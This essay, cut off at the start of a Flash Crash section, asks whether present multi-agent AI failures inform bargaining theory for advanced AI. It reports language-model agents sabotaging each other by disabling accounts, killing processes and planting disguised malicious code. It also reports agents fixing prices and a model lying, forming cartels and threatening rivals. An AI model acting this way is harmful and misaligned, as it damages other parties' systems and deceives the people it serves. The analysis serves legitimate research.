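# Do lessons from today's multi-agent AI failures apply to bargaining among advanced AI systems?

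## The question, and what could carry over from present systems to later ones

Multi-agent AI researchers study what happens when several AI systems act on one another, often on behalf of different people. Some study systems already in use, including programs that set prices, programs that trade shares, and language-model agents (language models that take actions over many steps, such as sending offers or running code). Others look ahead to advanced AI, which here means systems that pursue goals consistently, predict other agents well and can act on a large scale without human help. They worry mainly that two such systems might want the same thing, fail to agree on who gets what, and destroy a great deal in the resulting conflict. Nobody has seen this happen, so people who want to study it, or to persuade others to fund that work, often point to observed failures. It is uncertain how much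 those failures reveal about conflict between advanced systems.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, reports an experiment with three copies of the same model. The researchers started the copies on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same piece of server software, which sat on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours they came to regard one another as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

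Within two weeks, Anderson cited the experiment as a warning about later systems in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. Anderson also cites three real incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents coordinated to break into another company, Hugging Face. Anderson argues that as training by reward grows more aggressive, increasingly subtle mistakes may set off conflict, even among agents that are supposed to be cooperating.

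### The continuity assumption

Arguments of this kind rest on a continuity assumption, that findings about present AI systems carry over to much more capable later ones. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a cautious version of this assumption. It covers how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among "transformative" systems, ones that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton expected the architectures of these systems to differ a good deal from those of 2020, but gave two reasons to experiment on current systems anyway. Some parts of present deep learning may persist in the later systems, in which case today's experiments bear on them directly. If they do not persist, the work may still lay the groundwork for studying cooperation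 failures in the systems that are built instead.

These reasons justify very different expectations. A result about a present system is some evidence about a later one if the methods persist. If only the groundwork carries over, the result may be worthless as evidence, and the remaining benefit is practice at studying such systems.

Six years later, deep learning still underlies the leading systems, so the assumption that it would persist has held so far. The experiments themselves have carried over less well. The studies Clifton had in mind mostly used rewards to train small agents in simple games. The agents in Anthropic's experiment are language models that can use a whole computer, and researchers had to find out again how such agents treat one another.

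### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

"Multi-agent failure" covers problems that have little in common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides them into three types. In miscoordination, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

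Anthropic has produced an example of each. Miscoordination occurred when groups of up to 80 agents had to build a computer game together, and the older models wrote hundreds of clashing changes to shared files, then abandoned most of them. The fight over the server software was conflict. Collusion occurred when several agents competing as sellers had a private channel and agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

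The long-term danger is conflict between AI systems, but most of the evidence about pricing algorithms concerns collusion. Two pricing programs that keep prices high are cooperating at customers' expense. Taken at face value, this is mildly good news about conflict, because the programs found an arrangement that suited them both, and it would be odd to cite it as a sign that later systems will be unable to do so. It can support the true but much weaker claim that interacting systems reach outcomes their designers did not choose.

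Greater capability also need not affect all these failures in the same way. Agents that share a goal gain by telling each other the truth, so better communication and reasoning should reduce miscoordination. But agents with different goals sometimes gain by bluffing, and a more capable agent may also be better at bluffing.

### Bargaining, threats and commitment

Conflict between capable agents is hard to explain because a settlement can leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. Suppose two parties dispute 100 units of something. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, the winner takes everything, and each side loses the equivalent of 20 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each then expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 units from fighting. Any split between 30/70 and 70/30 is therefore better for both than fighting,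 and an even split leaves each party 20 units better off.

The same result holds when the odds are uneven. Let d be the prize, p the first party's chance of winning, and c the cost of fighting to each side. The first party expects pd − c from fighting and the second expects (1 − p)d − c, so both prefer a settlement that gives the first party between pd − c and pd + c. For example, if the prize is 100, fighting costs each side 20, and the first party would win four times in five, the first party expects 60 from fighting and the second expects nothing. Both do better with any split that gives the first party between 60 and 100. The width of this range is the sum of the two sides' costs, so a more destructive fight widens the range of settlements both prefer.

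Fearon needs three assumptions for this: the parties know that there is one true probability of victory, neither of them likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize. Clifton, following the political scientist Robert Powell, shows that the last one matters less than it seems. Two countries that cannot divide a territory can consult a war simulator they both trust and award the whole territory by a single draw from it. Each keeps the same chance of winning and saves the cost of the war. Something similar happened in several of Anthropic's runs with the model Mythos 5. The agents held a performance contest between their programming languages, and the losers gave up the codebase. (The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win.)

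A bargaining failure is an outcome, such as a fight, that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. One possible cause is private information, meaning facts about a party's own strength or willingness to fight that the other party does not know. Suppose each side in the first example has a secret reason to think it would win four times in five. Each now expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both 60. They could share what they know, but each has a motive to exaggerate. Fearon traces war between rational states to this problem and to the inability to make binding promises.

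A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the threat would also leave the threatener worse off. In Clifton's small model, the threatener decides whether to make a threat, and the target decides whether it would give in to one.

| | Threat | No threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target would give in | target −5, threatener 5 | 0 for both |
| Target would refuse | target −10, threatener −2 | 0 for both |

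Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. This game has two that involve no randomising. In one, the threatener threatens and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse, so the threatener leaves it alone. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the parties will play. If the threatener follows the first while the target follows the second, the target refuses the threat and they get −10 and −2, the worst result in the table for each.

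The table assumes that the threatener will carry out its threat. This is usually doubtful, because once the target has refused, carrying out the threat harms the threatener and gains it nothing. A target that sees this can safely refuse. The threatener therefore needs a credible commitment, which is a way of binding its future actions that others have good reason to believe. Commitments also support peaceful settlements, which are worth little if either side can back out later.

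Advanced AI is said to differ from present systems in its ability to make commitments, predict other agents and make believable threats. Clifton lists three things that machine intelligence may change: the ability to make credible commitments, the ability to modify oneself or build a successor, and the ability to model other agents. Self-modification matters to bargaining largely as a way to commit, because an agent that rewrites itself so that it must retaliate is bound more firmly than one that only promises to. Programs that can inspect each other can also make conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other party has committed to. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier work showed how such commitments can make cooperation possible between parties with no private information, and they study parties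 that have some. An agent that can bind itself and predict who will give in is well equipped to make threats.

The fight over the server software shows little of this. Anthropic describes lockouts, killed processes and disguised code, and the agents mostly misjudged one another. Its account mentions no demands backed by a binding threat.

### Five things that might carry over

Even so, the experiment might be informative about advanced AI in several ways. Five things could carry over from a present system to a later one: the possibility of a failure, the mechanism behind it, its measured frequency, a remedy or test method, and the researchers' skill. Evidence that one of these carries over need not be evidence that another does.

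A single run is enough to show that agents with conflicting instructions can sabotage one another without anyone asking them to, and no later result will change that. This refutes the view that AI agents never behave this way, but someone who thinks much more capable agents would behave differently can accept the logs as accurate and attribute the behaviour to the limitations of the models involved.

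Whether the fighting seen among today's agents would carry over to advanced AI depends on its cause. Anthropic suspects that the models that behaved worst, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. If that is the only cause, better prediction should fix the problem, and the experiment has almost no bearing on advanced AI, which by definition predicts other agents well. But a problem caused by incentives would persist, because a party that gains by overstating its strength will still gain by it when both sides are smarter. Counting more fights of the same kind will not reveal which cause is responsible. An experimenter would have to vary the suspected cause, for instance by telling the agents each other's instructions at the start, and see whether the fighting stops.

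The frequencies in such a study are probably its least applicable results for later systems, though they look the most solid. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce that all the agents accepted, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These are all Claude models facing the same task, yet a rate measured on one was badly wrong for another. The 98% also doesn't prove that the problem is going away, because the trend may not continue. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks can also resort to force more quickly.

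A test method can remain useful after its first results are outdated. Researchers can run the shared-codebase task on each new model, for example, whatever earlier models did. Whether the task resembles real work closely enough is a separate question, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. That gap already exists for present systems.

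Remedies are harder to carry over, even from one present-day failure to another. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents can agree on protocols might stop them from swamping a shared resource with requests, but competing sellers could use the same forum to fix prices. Anderson describes a remedy that misfired when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena, the model then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. The behaviour disappeared from a later model when Anthropic dropped both that training and some business-specific training it also blamed.

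The researchers' own skill is the most likely of the five to carry over, and it corresponds to Clifton's point about groundwork. People who have learned to build these experiments, and to notice when one has gone wrong, will be better at the next ones even if every present architecture disappears. But this argument cannot show that any particular failure is coming, because it does not require future systems to resemble present ones. It also justifies nearly any competent work on interacting agents, so it gives no reason to prefer one experiment to another. The skill might also do harm. Clifton warns that a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more effective and more likely, and mentions the argument that naive use of idealised models of rationality did more harm than good in parts of Cold War strategy.

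## Theory: which causes of conflict would remain between highly capable agents

Some conflicts come from mistakes, so agents that make fewer mistakes should have fewer of these conflicts. To find out which conflicts would remain, a theorist can assume that agents are perfectly rational and ask whether they would ever fight. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The agents in the essay maximise expected utility, which means they weight the value of each possible result by its probability and pick the action with the highest average. A damaging conflict between them is a bargaining failure.

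Clifton argues that highly capable agents can end up in costly conflict for only three reasons, apart from a few implausible edge cases. They may have private information that they can't or won't reveal, be unable to commit to a peaceful settlement, or fail to coordinate on one of the settlements open to them. Preferences that favour conflict make these three problems worse.

Clifton's list builds on Fearon's but drops the assumption that rational parties will settle on a good equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent does its best given its beliefs about the others, so the list also includes coordination failures.

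Fearon deliberately excludes disagreements caused by bounded rationality from the theory. For example, military analysts in two countries may have the same facts and still disagree about who would win, because war is complicated and some analysts reason about it better than others. This is the most hopeful case for AI, since better reasoning directly removes this cause of conflict. The agents that fought over Anthropic's server software, and kept misjudging one another's goals, seem to be an example.

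### Private information

In the same 100-unit dispute, each side loses 20 units if they fight, whoever wins. A makes B a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether B is weak (a 50% chance of winning) or strong (an 80% chance). A weak B expects 30 units from fighting and a strong B expects 60, so each accepts any offer of at least that much.

| A offers B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
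| 60 | B accepts, A keeps 40 | B accepts, A keeps 40 |
| 30 | B accepts, A keeps 70 | B fights, A expects 0 |

If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 30, only a weak B accepts, so A earns 70w on average, where w is the probability that B is weak. This is more than 40 whenever w exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If w is 70%, A does best to offer 30, which earns it 49 on average, and the two sides fight 30% of the time. A more intelligent A with the same information would make the same offer, because A's reasoning is already correct.

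A can't find out how strong B is by asking. A weak B that passes for strong gets 60 instead of 30, so both types would claim to be strong. Fearon proves more generally that if announcements don't themselves change either side's payoffs, then in any equilibrium where A doesn't randomise, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. In July 1914, Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but such warnings had little effect in Berlin.

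Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more informative, because a state less willing to fight might not dare to send them. But they often work by creating a risk of war, and Fearon notes that they can make war more likely overall.

Advanced AI systems might be able to prove their strength instead. Suppose B can let A verify B's strength, and A promises 61 to any B that proves strong. A strong B will accept, so A can infer that a B that stays quiet is weak and offer it 30. Nobody fights, and with w at 70%, A's average rises from 49 to 60.7. The same reasoning works with many levels of strength. Once the strongest reveal themselves, the next strongest have nothing to gain by hiding among the rest, and so on down.

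B may not want this, though. If w is 50%, A already prefers the safe offer of 60, so there is no war to prevent. Once disclosure is possible, a strong B gets 61 and a weak one gets 30, an average of 45.5, which is less than the 60 it would otherwise get. A designer who doesn't yet know how strong B will be might therefore prefer to make it impossible to inspect. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains related games in which adding an informed AI lowers a defender's expected payoff. The AI could avoid this harm by committing in advance to stay silent, but once it knows the facts, it has a reason to speak.

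Disclosure can also expose a weakness or give away a plan. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Fearon attributes much of the gap to what the Japanese knew and the Russians didn't, some of it from better military intelligence. If Japan had explained its estimate to Russia, it would have helped Russia prepare.

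AI agents might get around this too. Clifton imagines two agents making copies of themselves that inspect each other and report back only what the agents need to reach a deal. Or B could disclose only if A first commits not to exploit what it learns. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper, gives examples in which conditional disclosure makes an efficient outcome possible and unconditional disclosure does not. Agents that can both disclose and commit conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium. Clifton concludes that if they still fail to disclose, the obstacle must be technical.

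So greater capability would remove this cause of conflict if it let agents prove things about themselves. Getting better at guessing things about each other would help less, because an agent that improves at guessing probably also improves at hiding.

### Inability to commit to peace

Parties that know each other's strength exactly may still fight if they can't rely on each other's promises. Suppose A and B are evenly matched today, but next year B will be able to win four times in five. A expects 30 units from fighting now. If A waits, fighting will be worth nothing to it, and B will be able to demand almost the whole prize. B could promise A 40 units permanently, which both would prefer to fighting today. But next year B will have no reason to keep the promise, so A may attack now. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem and argues that a shift in power would not be enough to cause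 war by itself. Parties that draw lots for a prize they can't divide face a similar problem, because the loser has no reason to concede unless something binds it.

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which a player who defects gains 1 unit and the other player loses 2.

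| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they get 1 each when they could have had 2. An unconditional promise doesn't solve this, because if A binds itself to cooperate no matter what, B still gains by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can solve it. If A binds itself to cooperate only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. People usually find it hard to make such commitments without a contract that someone else enforces.

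Agents might be able to make commitments directly through software. Suppose each player submits a program to choose its move, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies of it cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

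Checking for copies is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their bargaining software separately would never cooperate this way.

A more robust method is to look for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

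Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the search limit is high enough, even though each appears to be waiting for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Both will cooperate if they find a proof of P, so the proof system can establish that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can establish this about a statement can also prove the statement. So there is a proof of P, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The limit on proof length calls for a special version of the theorem, which gives the 2016 paper its title. Programs of this type don't have to be copies to cooperate because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, they reason about each other's behaviour and not about the wording of the code.

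*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) works out how much conditional commitments can achieve in general. In one example, two divorcing spouses each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are aggressive towards everyone, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards anyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other side's lawyer would then be aggressive.

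Their theorem covers any two-player game with a finite number of strategies and payoffs that both players know. In such a game, voluntary conditional commitments can produce, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by acting together, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In principle, then, two parties that can make such commitments and have no private information always have a peaceful equilibrium.

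The commitments need careful design. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment rather than on the resulting action. The parties must therefore be able to see each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that the resulting commitments may not be compatible.

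Partial transparency might be enough for some cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that get only limited information about each other, as when one company can question another's model but can't look inside it. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a model of selection, where strategies that earn more become more common.

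Advanced AI could probably remove the inability to commit more completely than any other cause Clifton lists. But the ability to commit is also useful for extortion and brinkmanship, which is why Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use". Clifton warns that a partial improvement could increase the total losses from conflict by encouraging more threats. The evidence offered is unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, so it is hard to judge how general the effect is.

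### Miscoordination and commitment races

In the evenly matched dispute, each party can secure 30 by fighting, so under the theorem of Kalai and colleagues every split between 30/70 and 70/30 can be an equilibrium. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among these splits, and the parties rank them in opposite order. They could therefore make incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met.

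Suppose A and B know everything about each other's strength. Each binds itself in advance to demand either 60 or 40, without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they share the 20 units left over.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 40 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A demands 60 | 60, 40 | fight: 30, 30 |

Let x be A's estimate of the chance that B demands 40. Then A expects 60x + 30(1 − x) from demanding 60, and 50x + 40(1 − x) from demanding 40. Demanding 60 is better if x is more than one half. If each party thinks it 60% likely that the other will demand 40, both demand 60, and they fight.

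Both estimates were wrong, though both parties may have reasoned well. Disclosure after they have committed themselves can't prevent the fight, because they would only learn that it is coming. Making the commitments more credible would only make the fight more certain.

If B has not yet bound itself when it learns that A is bound to demand 60, B's best reply is to demand 40, because a fight would be worth only 30 to B. A gains by moving first, and B would have done better not to look. Each party therefore has a reason to bind itself early, before it knows much about the other. Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), argues that this pressure could lead advanced AI systems into disaster.

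Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten someone if it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it worries about its reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what a later one does. Who counts as first depends on how much each agent had learned about the other's commitments when it made its own, not on clock time. The agents would do better as a group if they thought longer before committing, but each can gain by cutting its thinking short.

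In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they define bullying differently. One objects to demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other to demands for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give. Years later they meet and go to war.

The Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are both respectable definitions of a fair deal, but they can produce very different splits. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, they get nothing if they disagree, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, because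 A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50. If A treats any offer below 67 as bullying, and B treats any demand above 50 as bullying, each will think the other is bullying it.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AGIs, because people can't bind themselves on a whim, whereas an AGI might do so by altering its own code. An AGI might also be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among many other powerful agents. Besides, people do fight at great cost where there is no government to stop them. Still, Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments will happen by default.

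Conditional commitments could also help here. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of them, in which agents whose demands clash move to a second round of bargaining over how to resolve the clash, and to a third if necessary. Safe Pareto improvements are a related failsafe, meant to leave all parties at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. But the agents have to build in the failsafe before they make binding commitments, and their demands in the fallback rounds might also be incompatible.

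Greater capability might remove the other causes of conflict, but it doesn't remove the incentive to commit early. Agents that predict each other better might reach the same estimates more often and so avoid clashes. But they would also gain more from committing early, because more agents would be able to notice the commitment and yield to it.

### Preferences that favour conflict

So far, both parties have cared only about their own share. Suppose instead that they are spiteful, and each counts every unit the other gets as half a unit lost to itself. A party that receives s units from a settlement then values it at s − 0.5(100 − s), and values an evenly matched fight at 30 − 0.5(30) = 15, so it will accept a settlement only if s is at least 43.3. The range of splits that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 40 units wide to about 13. If each counts the other's gains as a full loss, the only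 split both would accept is an even one, and neither strictly prefers it to fighting.

Conflict can also arise between unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept anything other than their preferred settlement. Two such agents behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Agents with a taste for risk are also more willing to gamble on a fight. Clifton thinks the extremes are unlikely, such as an agent that cares only about harming another. Milder forms are still dangerous because they narrow the range of acceptable settlements, so a smaller misjudgement or a slightly excessive demand is enough to start a fight.

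Greater capability does not remove such preferences, because they are part of a system's propensity (what it tends to do) rather than its capability (what it is able to do). A very intelligent spiteful agent will probably be better at causing harm than a less intelligent one.

Clifton gives two ways in which AI systems might acquire spiteful preferences. First, if training rewards an agent for doing better than its opponents, the agent can improve its relative score by harming them, even if it also does some harm to itself. Biologists have proposed similar selection pressures to explain spite in animals. Second, people often assume that the other side's gain must be their loss, even when both could gain, and an AI that learns from human behaviour might mistake this error for spite. Both depend on training choices that developers can change.

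### Whether capable agents would solve bargaining themselves

Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, calls the optimistic view the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The hypothesis is that as AI systems approach AGI, they will become so good at cooperating that they can solve global coordination problems. If that is right, people can concentrate on making AI safe and leave the bargaining to the AIs.

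One proposal is for two parties to put their AI delegates in a sealed environment that releases only an agreed deal or a report that there is no deal. The delegates could then speak freely without giving away secrets. Dafoe finds Carl Shulman's idea even more compelling. Two AIs would jointly build a third, each would check the third for hidden bias towards the other side, and both would then hand over power to it. This would solve the commitment problem if the checks work.

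Dafoe argues against the hypothesis. People share a biology and much of their culture, and they want a fairly limited range of things. Democracies can even read each other's newspapers. AI systems might have goals that are much stranger and harder to discern. In principle one AI could inspect another's internal workings, but a negotiating party has little reason to allow it. The inspected system might also contain a backdoor, a small hidden feature that completely changes its behaviour under certain conditions, so the inspector could understand everything it saw and still be wrong about what the system will do.

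We also can't rely on the pleasant manner of today's chatbots. Dafoe distinguishes cooperative skill from niceness. People who send an AI to bargain for them want it to serve their interests, so competition will tend to favour loyal delegates over generous ones. Whether those delegates can find deals that suit both sides depends on their skill.

Another reason for optimism is that threats might die out among highly capable agents. As in Clifton's threat game, nobody has a reason to threaten an agent that is known to refuse. If capable agents can predict one another's policies, perhaps they would all adopt a policy of refusing.

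A similar policy might work against excessive demands. Clifton cites a proposal by Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. One version is to refuse unfair deals just often enough that nobody profits by asking for them. Suppose B considers an even split fair, and A demands 60. If B accepts with probability q and otherwise fights, A expects 60q + 30(1 − q), which is no more than 50 as long as q is at most two thirds. So B accepts a little less than two thirds of the time, and A has no reason to demand 60. If A sincerely thinks 60 is fair and demands it anyway, they fight slightly more than a third of the time, which is much better than always fighting but still leaves a lot of conflict.

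These policies deter only an opponent that learns of them before fixing its own demands. A threatener may have bound itself long ago, expecting most targets to give in. When it meets a target that refuses, it carries out the threat, even though this now hurts both. A can also use the reasoning behind a firm refusal, binding itself to demand 60 whatever B's policy is and hoping that agents like B will adjust. It is not obvious which of them should adjust, particularly if they disagree about what is fair.

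The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because early AGIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves, examine an opponent's workings or foresee the consequences of their own commitments. Clifton writes that during that period they "may not be much better than humans" at solving information and commitment problems. Competition could lengthen the period if building a more transparent successor takes time, since an agent that stops to build one may fall behind a rival that doesn't.

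Verification may also have permanent limits. Clifton gives the example of two vast AI civilisations. Each could learn how willing the other is to fight only by running computationally intensive simulations of it, and even then, each might be unable to confirm that the other had disclosed the real facts. If so, better inspection tools would not fully solve the problem, because what they have to inspect would grow more complex as well.

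The disagreement is narrower than it may seem. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and objects only that the usual arguments for this are overconfident. That seems about right. The optimists have shown that capable agents could have good solutions available, which is a reason for hope, but they haven't shown that the agents will adopt compatible ones in time. The pessimists' models don't show that a fight is likely either, because the thresholds of 4/7 and one half come from the payoffs in the examples, and nobody knows what payoffs or beliefs advanced systems would have.

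### What theory implies about evidence from present systems

The causes of conflict that worry theorists most don't depend on agents misreading one another's goals. If today's agents fight mainly because of such misreading, a high or falling rate of fighting is only weak evidence about the danger later.

Private information is a more promising subject for present-day experiments. A test in which language models overstate their strength to get better terms could involve the same mechanism as a later conflict, because the incentive to bluff persists. The remedies may differ, however. The test may exaggerate the problem if its agents cannot prove their claims but later systems can, and it may hide the problem if its agents can prove everything easily and perfectly.

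Commitment races and carried-out threats require agents that can bind themselves and recognise when others have done so. Present systems mostly lack these abilities unless an experimenter supplies them. Optimists and pessimists would therefore both expect such races and threats to be absent from the record of deployed systems, so their absence supports neither side. For preferences such as spite, the useful evidence is about training. If rewarding relative success makes present models spiteful, the same could happen to later models trained in the same way, however capable they are.

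Evidence from today's systems may be most relevant to the early period Clifton describes, when AI systems can do serious damage but can't yet verify each other's claims or make reliable commitments. Agents at that stage would be more like today's language-model agents than like programs that prove theorems about each other's code.

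## Observation of deployed systems: fuel prices, market crashes and agents at work

Companies have let programs set prices and trade shares for many years. These programs are much simpler than language models, but they handle real money and interact outside experiments. If they have caused harm in the ways theorists worry about, the danger exists outside theoretical models too. A case counts as evidence of this only if one party predicted another's choices, made a threat or committed itself to a demand.

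### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The authorities introduced the rule because they worried about high prices and collusion, but it also lets stations watch each other's prices. In 2017, pricing software that learns from experience became widely available. It trains on past prices, sales and costs, then keeps adjusting as the results of each new price come in. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how this software affected margins, the gap between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

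The economists could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list the four signs they used: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals' price changes, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

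Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. An ambitious manager, for instance, might buy the software and raise margins by other means. The economists therefore used differences in adoption that came from brand headquarters, which can subsidise the software for their stations. They could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. On this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The method assumes that headquarters did not change their stations' pricing in some other way at the same time.

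A higher margin could come from better demand forecasting by the software rather than weaker competition, so the economists compared different kinds of local market.

| Local market | Effect of adoption on margins |
| --- | --- |
| One station, which adopts | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost 40% higher than where none adopt |

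Better forecasting should also have helped stations without rivals and raised margins somewhat where only some stations adopted. The pattern fits weaker competition much better.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. They take this delay as a sign that the programs gradually learned not to compete. Simulated pricing algorithms can also take a long time to settle on high prices. But managers could also have raised margins by changing the software's settings during that year.

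Where every station had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Suppose a station earns an extra €50 for every hour that it is cheaper than its only rival. If the rival takes four hours to respond, the station earns an extra €200 from a price cut. If the rival responds in five minutes, the station earns only about €4 extra and both are left with a lower price, so it has little reason to undercut.

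Part of this finding follows from the method, because a fast reaction to rivals is one of the four signs used to identify adoption. But the method doesn't explain why the change affected only price cuts.

A shared supplier is another possible explanation. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations use the same product, a single system might coordinate their prices directly, without two systems having to learn about each other. Assad and colleagues could not see which product each station used. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census to find out.

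American landlords have faced a similar accusation, with people more directly involved. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. They alleged that RealPage used competing landlords' private data in its recommendations and discouraged landlords from setting rents independently, according to the law firm Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has since approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, and that RealPage maintains its use of the data lowered rents.

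The size of the German effect is less certain than its direction. The 2021 draft used three signs of adoption, while the final version used four. The draft classified 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9%. Hammond and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. They use figures from an even earlier version, which estimated that margins rose 28% in markets with two stations and 9% in all markets with competition.

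The fuel stations come closer to strategic interaction than any other system in this section. Their software takes rivals' prices as an input and can learn how profits change after a price cut, including any loss caused by a rival's response. This is a basic form of prediction that doesn't require any idea of what the rival wants. Matching a rival's price cut resembles carrying out a threat, but nobody has to announce it beforehand. Matching may also be the most profitable reply, whereas carrying out a threat leaves the one who made it worse off.

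The case for commitment is a little stronger. According to the developers, most buyers let the software run without human intervention, so a station that installs it in effect lets a program choose its responses. But the owner can still switch the program off, and there is no evidence that any owners bought it to bind themselves.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to a very large sale on an already bad day. MarketWatch summarised the report in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

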